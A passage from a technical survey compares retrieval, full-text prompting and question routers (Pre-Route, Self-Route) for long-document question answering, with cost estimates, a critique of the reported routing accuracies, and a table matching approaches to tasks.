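| Qwen-Max | 3.20 | 3.36 | 3.28 (37%) | 3.31 (23%) |

The two smaller readers did better with retrieval and the three larger ones with the full text. A designer could get most of the benefit of routing by testing which approach suits the reader and always using that one. Pre-Route scored at most 0.03 above the better fixed choice, and scored below that choice for two of the larger readers. Its main advantage over the full text is its lower cost.

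That saving can be estimated. If p is the share of questions sent to the full text, the average costs are

Self-Route = R + p · F

Pre-Route = D + p · F + (1 − p) · R

where R is the cost of answering from retrieved passages, F the cost of answering from the full text and D the cost of the routing decision. Chen, Li and colleagues put F at about $28 per thousand questions for a 100,000-token document. Self-Route's first attempt costs $0.76 per thousand, which is a fair estimate of R, and Pre-Route's decisions cost $1.07. With Qwen3-235B as the reader, a thousand questions would cost about $12.30 with Self-Route and $9.80 with Pre-Route.

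Caching removes most of this saving when many questions concern the same document. With cached text at a tenth of the usual price, a thousand questions would cost $2.80 with the full text, about $2.40 with Pre-Route and $1.90 with Self-Route, excluding the cost of first reading the document. Routing is therefore most useful when each document gets only a few questions, because caching then saves little.

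Chen, Li and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate the large router, using only examples where the large router had chosen well. This cut the cost of routing to $0.16 per thousand decisions, and the small readers scored nearly the same.

The evidence that these routers choose well is weaker. Chen, Li and colleagues count the full text as the right choice only if it gives a better answer, and retrieval otherwise. With Qwen3-235B as the reader, Pre-Route chose correctly 72% of the time and Self-Route 56%, but a router that always chose retrieval would have scored 66%. Pre-Route is also given the question's type, and LaRA's types include questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Pre-Route improved most on these, but real users' questions don't come with such labels.

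They argue that language models already have a hidden ability to route, because accuracy without guidelines rose from about 53% with one attempt to 87% with the best of eight. But there are only two options, so if one right attempt in eight is enough, random guessing would score over 99%.

On LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice test that the team did not use to develop the router, Qwen3-235B answered 49% of the questions correctly with Pre-Route and 46% with Self-Route. Pre-Route sent 39% of the questions to the full text, and Self-Route sent 57%. When the model reasoned before answering, both routers scored 50%, between retrieval (45%) and the full text (52%). The routing accuracies reported for this test can't be right as defined, because they imply that the full text was right and retrieval was wrong on 54% of the questions, although the full text was right on only 47%.

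### Matching the approach to the task

A practical router could combine the two designs by sending questions that clearly need several scenes straight to full-context prompting and trying retrieval first on the rest. The table below assumes a strong model. With a small model, retrieval is the safer default even if the book fits in the context window. "Many" questions means enough for the graph to save more than it costs to build at the provider's prices, which could be ten or several hundred.

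| Document length | Type of question | Number of questions | Checkable citations needed? | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits in the window | Any | Few | No | Full text |
| Fits in the window | Any | Many, close together | No | Full text with caching |
| Fits in the window | Several facts from different chapters | Any | Yes | Full text, with the model quoting its evidence first and a program checking the quotations |
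| Fits in the window | Single, clearly worded facts | Many, spread over weeks | Yes | Passage retrieval, with the full text as a fallback when the reader refuses |
| Too long for the window | Single facts | Any | Yes | Passage retrieval |
| Too long for the window | Several linked facts | Few | Yes | Repeated passage searches |
| Too long for the window | Several linked facts | Many | Yes | A graph that finds original passages, as in HippoRAG 2 |
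| Too long for the window | Themes of the whole collection | Many | No | GraphRAG's community reports |
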